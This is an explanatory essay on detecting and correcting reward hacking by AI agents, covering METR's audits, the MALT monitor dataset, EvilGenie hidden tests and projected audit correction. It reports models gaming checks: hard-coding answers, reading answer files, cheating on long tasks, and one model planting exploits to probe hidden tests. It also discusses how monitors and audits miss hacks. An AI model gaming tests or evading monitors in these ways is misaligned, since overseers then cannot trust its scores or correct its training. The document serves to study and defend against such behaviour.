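METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small audit of this mixed kind. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on o3's hidden reasoning from 2,752 queries METR had made. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random cases from the rest. The review confirmed that the classifier had found real examples, which was METR's main purpose. But ten random cases are too few to show much about what it missed. Even if all ten were clean, up to 26% of the remainder could contain hacking.

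Instead of waiting for suspicious cases to occur, a team can construct them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this for rewards that a neural network learns from human labels. Their method, ReQueST, invents a trajectory $\tau$ by maximising

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is a learned model's estimate of how realistic the trajectory is. One choice of $J$ is the total reward the network predicts, which yields behaviour that the network rates highly and that may be a hack. Other choices look for low predicted reward, for novelty, or for disagreement between several copies of the network. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the networks train on the new labels. If $\lambda$ is too low, the trajectories may make no sense to the user, and if it is too high, they stay too ordinary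 to expose mistakes.

In a navigation task, the resulting reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. The experiments show that well-chosen questions reduce the number of labels needed, but Reddy and colleagues used simulated users who always knew the right label, so they didn't test whether people could answer those questions correctly.

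### How METR finds and reviews cheating

METR's work shows how much the result of an audit depends on which runs people read. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks with open-ended scores, METR looked for implausibly high scores. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks whose scores cannot exceed 1, it had a language model flag suspicious transcripts. Both filters raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs. In three groups of RE-Bench tasks where high-scoring runs contained hacks, reviewers then read every run and found far more hacking attempts, many of which the score filter had missed because they failed and left the score low.

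METR also tried both filters on the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language model found four hacks, and the score filter found two of those and one more. Biologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. Here, the overlap suggests that the score filter catches about half of all hacks. Since it caught three, there may have been six, one of which both filters missed. This estimate assumes that the filters miss hacks independently. Blatant hacks are probably easier for both to catch, so the true number may well be higher, and METR warns that its counts could be significant underestimates.

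METR (2025) later built the MALT dataset to test monitors. It contains transcripts of 10,919 runs, of which people reviewed 2,690. The reviewed runs include 1,014 benign ones and 103 in which a model hacked without being prompted to. Most of the other reviewed runs come from models that METR had told to underperform or sabotage the task. METR presumes the 8,229 unreviewed runs are benign but expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong.

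To find natural hacks for MALT, METR looked for unusual scores, ran automated classifiers and searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "fast path". A hack with an ordinary score and no such words was therefore less likely to be included. METR cautions that the frequency of its labels is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. For the same reason, monitors that do well on MALT may do worse on hacks that these methods would miss.

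Detected cheating can dominate a measurement of a model's ability. METR (2026) tried to estimate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
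|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but undetected cheating still counts as success and raises the estimate. Counting detected cheating as failure may lower the estimate, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

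METR assessed agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR writes that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Tests that the agent cannot see

In programming, a team can automate part of the audit by holding back some tests. A program that stores the answers to the visible tests will usually fail on new inputs. Someone must still supply the right outputs for the hidden tests, but they don't need a reference program.

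*EvilGenie* measures how well this works on 154 hard contest problems. It holds back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. Three commercial coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, attempted every problem. Of their 462 submissions, 14 passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Reviewers classified seven of these as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning partial methods that happen to suit many of the tests. The other four were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden test; three used inefficient algorithms and one missed an edge case.

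Hidden tests are weaker against heuristics. A program might search exhaustively when the input is small and return 0 when it is large, which works if 0 is usually the right answer. If such a program is right on 95% of a test collection, it will pass ten hidden tests from that collection 60% of the time. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every visible and hidden test.

Another 26 of Claude Code's submissions were heuristics that failed a visible test, so a team that examines only successful programs would miss them. Because these submissions earned no reward for success, missing them matters less for training than for estimating how often the agent tries to cut corners.

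A language model that read the problem and the submitted program detected hacks better than the hidden tests did. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known hacks. *EvilGenie* found that adding hidden tests to GPT-5's verdicts helped little. However, contest programs are short, and a hack that no method detected would probably not have been counted as a miss.

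The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. Hidden tests from the same collection can have the same fault. On these nine problems, an honest program could fail the hidden tests, and each agent had one hack that also passed them. The tests also have to stay hidden, and GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about one task's hidden tests.

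### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also supply the information needed to control training selectively. Each audit rules out every labelling that disagrees with its result. Moya and colleagues use these results to change the model's updates, a method they call projected audit correction.

As before, training follows the gradient $g_R$ of the acceptance rate $p$. Let $p_{H_A}$ be the probability that the model produces one of the hacks that auditors have identified. Subtracting a multiple of its gradient, $\lambda\nabla p_{H_A}$, from each update steers the model away from those hacks. But correct responses and hacks often share features, such as the right format, so the subtraction can also make correct responses rarer.

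The remedy is to remove the part of the correction that lies along $g_R$:

$$u=-\lambda P_\perp\nabla p_{H_A},\qquad P_\perp=I-\frac{g_R\,g_R^\top}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}.$$

The correction $u$ is now orthogonal to $g_R$, so it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct responses.

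Consider a model with two parameters, where $\nabla p_G=(2,-1)$ for correct responses and $\nabla p_H=(2,1)$ for hacks, and suppose auditors have identified all the hacks. Then $g_R=(4,0)$. With $\lambda=1$, the correction without projection is $(-2,-1)$, which lowers the probability of hacks at a rate of 5 and the probability of correct responses at a rate of 3. With projection, the correction is $(0,-1)$, which lowers the probability of hacks at a rate of 1 and raises the probability of correct responses at the same rate.

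The correction must also outweigh the verifier's reward for hacking. By Theorem 5.1, hacks become rarer and correct responses more common if

$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp\nabla p_H\rVert^2>\nabla p_H^\top g_R.$$

In the example, the left side is $\lambda$ and the right side is 8. With $\lambda=10$, hacks change at a rate of −2 and correct responses at +18. With $\lambda=2$, hacks grow at 6 and correct responses at 10, so the hacked share still falls if the two groups start out equally likely.

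The theorem also limits the hacked share over time. Suppose the verifier's reward never pushes the log odds of hacking up at a rate above $D$, and the correction stays strong enough that $\lVert P_\perp\nabla p_H\rVert^2/p\ge\kappa q$ for some positive constant $\kappa$. Then

$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big).$$

With $D=0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa=2$, a hacked share that starts at 30% is at most 8.4% at time 1, and this upper bound then falls toward 5%.

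The theorem requires the audits to cover every hack the model has any chance of producing, but a team with labels that complete would already have solved the detection problem. Moya and colleagues show that partial audits can be enough if the gradient from the known hacks, after projection, points in roughly the same direction as the gradient from all hacks. A team can also audit accepted responses at random and divide each hack's contribution by its probability of being selected, as in the estimate of 218 hacks. This gives the right gradient on average, even if a monitor influences the selection, as long as every accepted response has some chance of being audited. Hacks with a low probability of selection get large weights, which make individual updates unreliable.

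In contextual bandits where half of the accepted responses were hacks at the start, the projected correction with full audits steadily raised correctness and reduced hacks. Without projection, correctness and hacks both fell at first. Moya and colleagues then varied the share of accepted responses in a fixed audit set from none to all. For a neural-network policy, hacks remained common when the share was small and almost disappeared when it was large.

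They also tested the method on the small language model that had learned to copy a misleading hint. The table gives averages over five runs, measured on test prompts after 20 rounds of training.

| Training | Chance of auditing an accepted response | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier only | 0% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
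| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

At the 25% audit rate, the projected correction needed 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. Projection didn't improve the final result, but it helped early on. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

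These are large effects for so few labels, but the task is well suited to auditing. The same exploit works on every prompt, so finding one copied hint helps suppress all the others, and the labels contained no mistakes. Seventy-two audits would probably achieve much less against dozens of unrelated exploits.

### Answers that people cannot recognise

An auditor who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one has much the same weakness as the verifier. If the auditor accepts every error of some type, 300 clean audits give no evidence of how common that type is. The impossibility results then apply to the responses that both the verifier and the auditor accept.

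Correcting the training with projected audit correction could make matters worse. The method would treat errors that fool the auditor as correct responses, so it could shift probability from recognisable hacks to those errors. If it shifted 20 percentage points, the audits would show a 20-point gain in correctness when there had been none.

METR already finds some hacks hard to identify. In its 2025 report, METR says that recognising a hack can require familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code, and that it might lose confidence in its manual reviews in the future. Even after careful reading, the right label can be unclear. For example, on one programming task, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, although the agents had nothing to gain from it.

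A team can sometimes get reliable labels without being able to judge the whole answer. For example, one input that produces a demonstrably wrong output proves that a program is faulty, even if nobody could confirm that a program is correct. A team can also score a forecast once the event has happened, but if a policy's effects take decades to appear, the results may come too late to use.

A team that instead audits only the tasks people can judge, and assumes that hacking is equally common on the rest, can be badly wrong. In METR's tests, o3 hacked in 0.7% of its HCAST runs but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where it could see the entire scoring function and the tasks may have been harder. An audit of 300 random HCAST runs would have found about two hacks and given no sign of the roughly 30% rate on RE-Bench.
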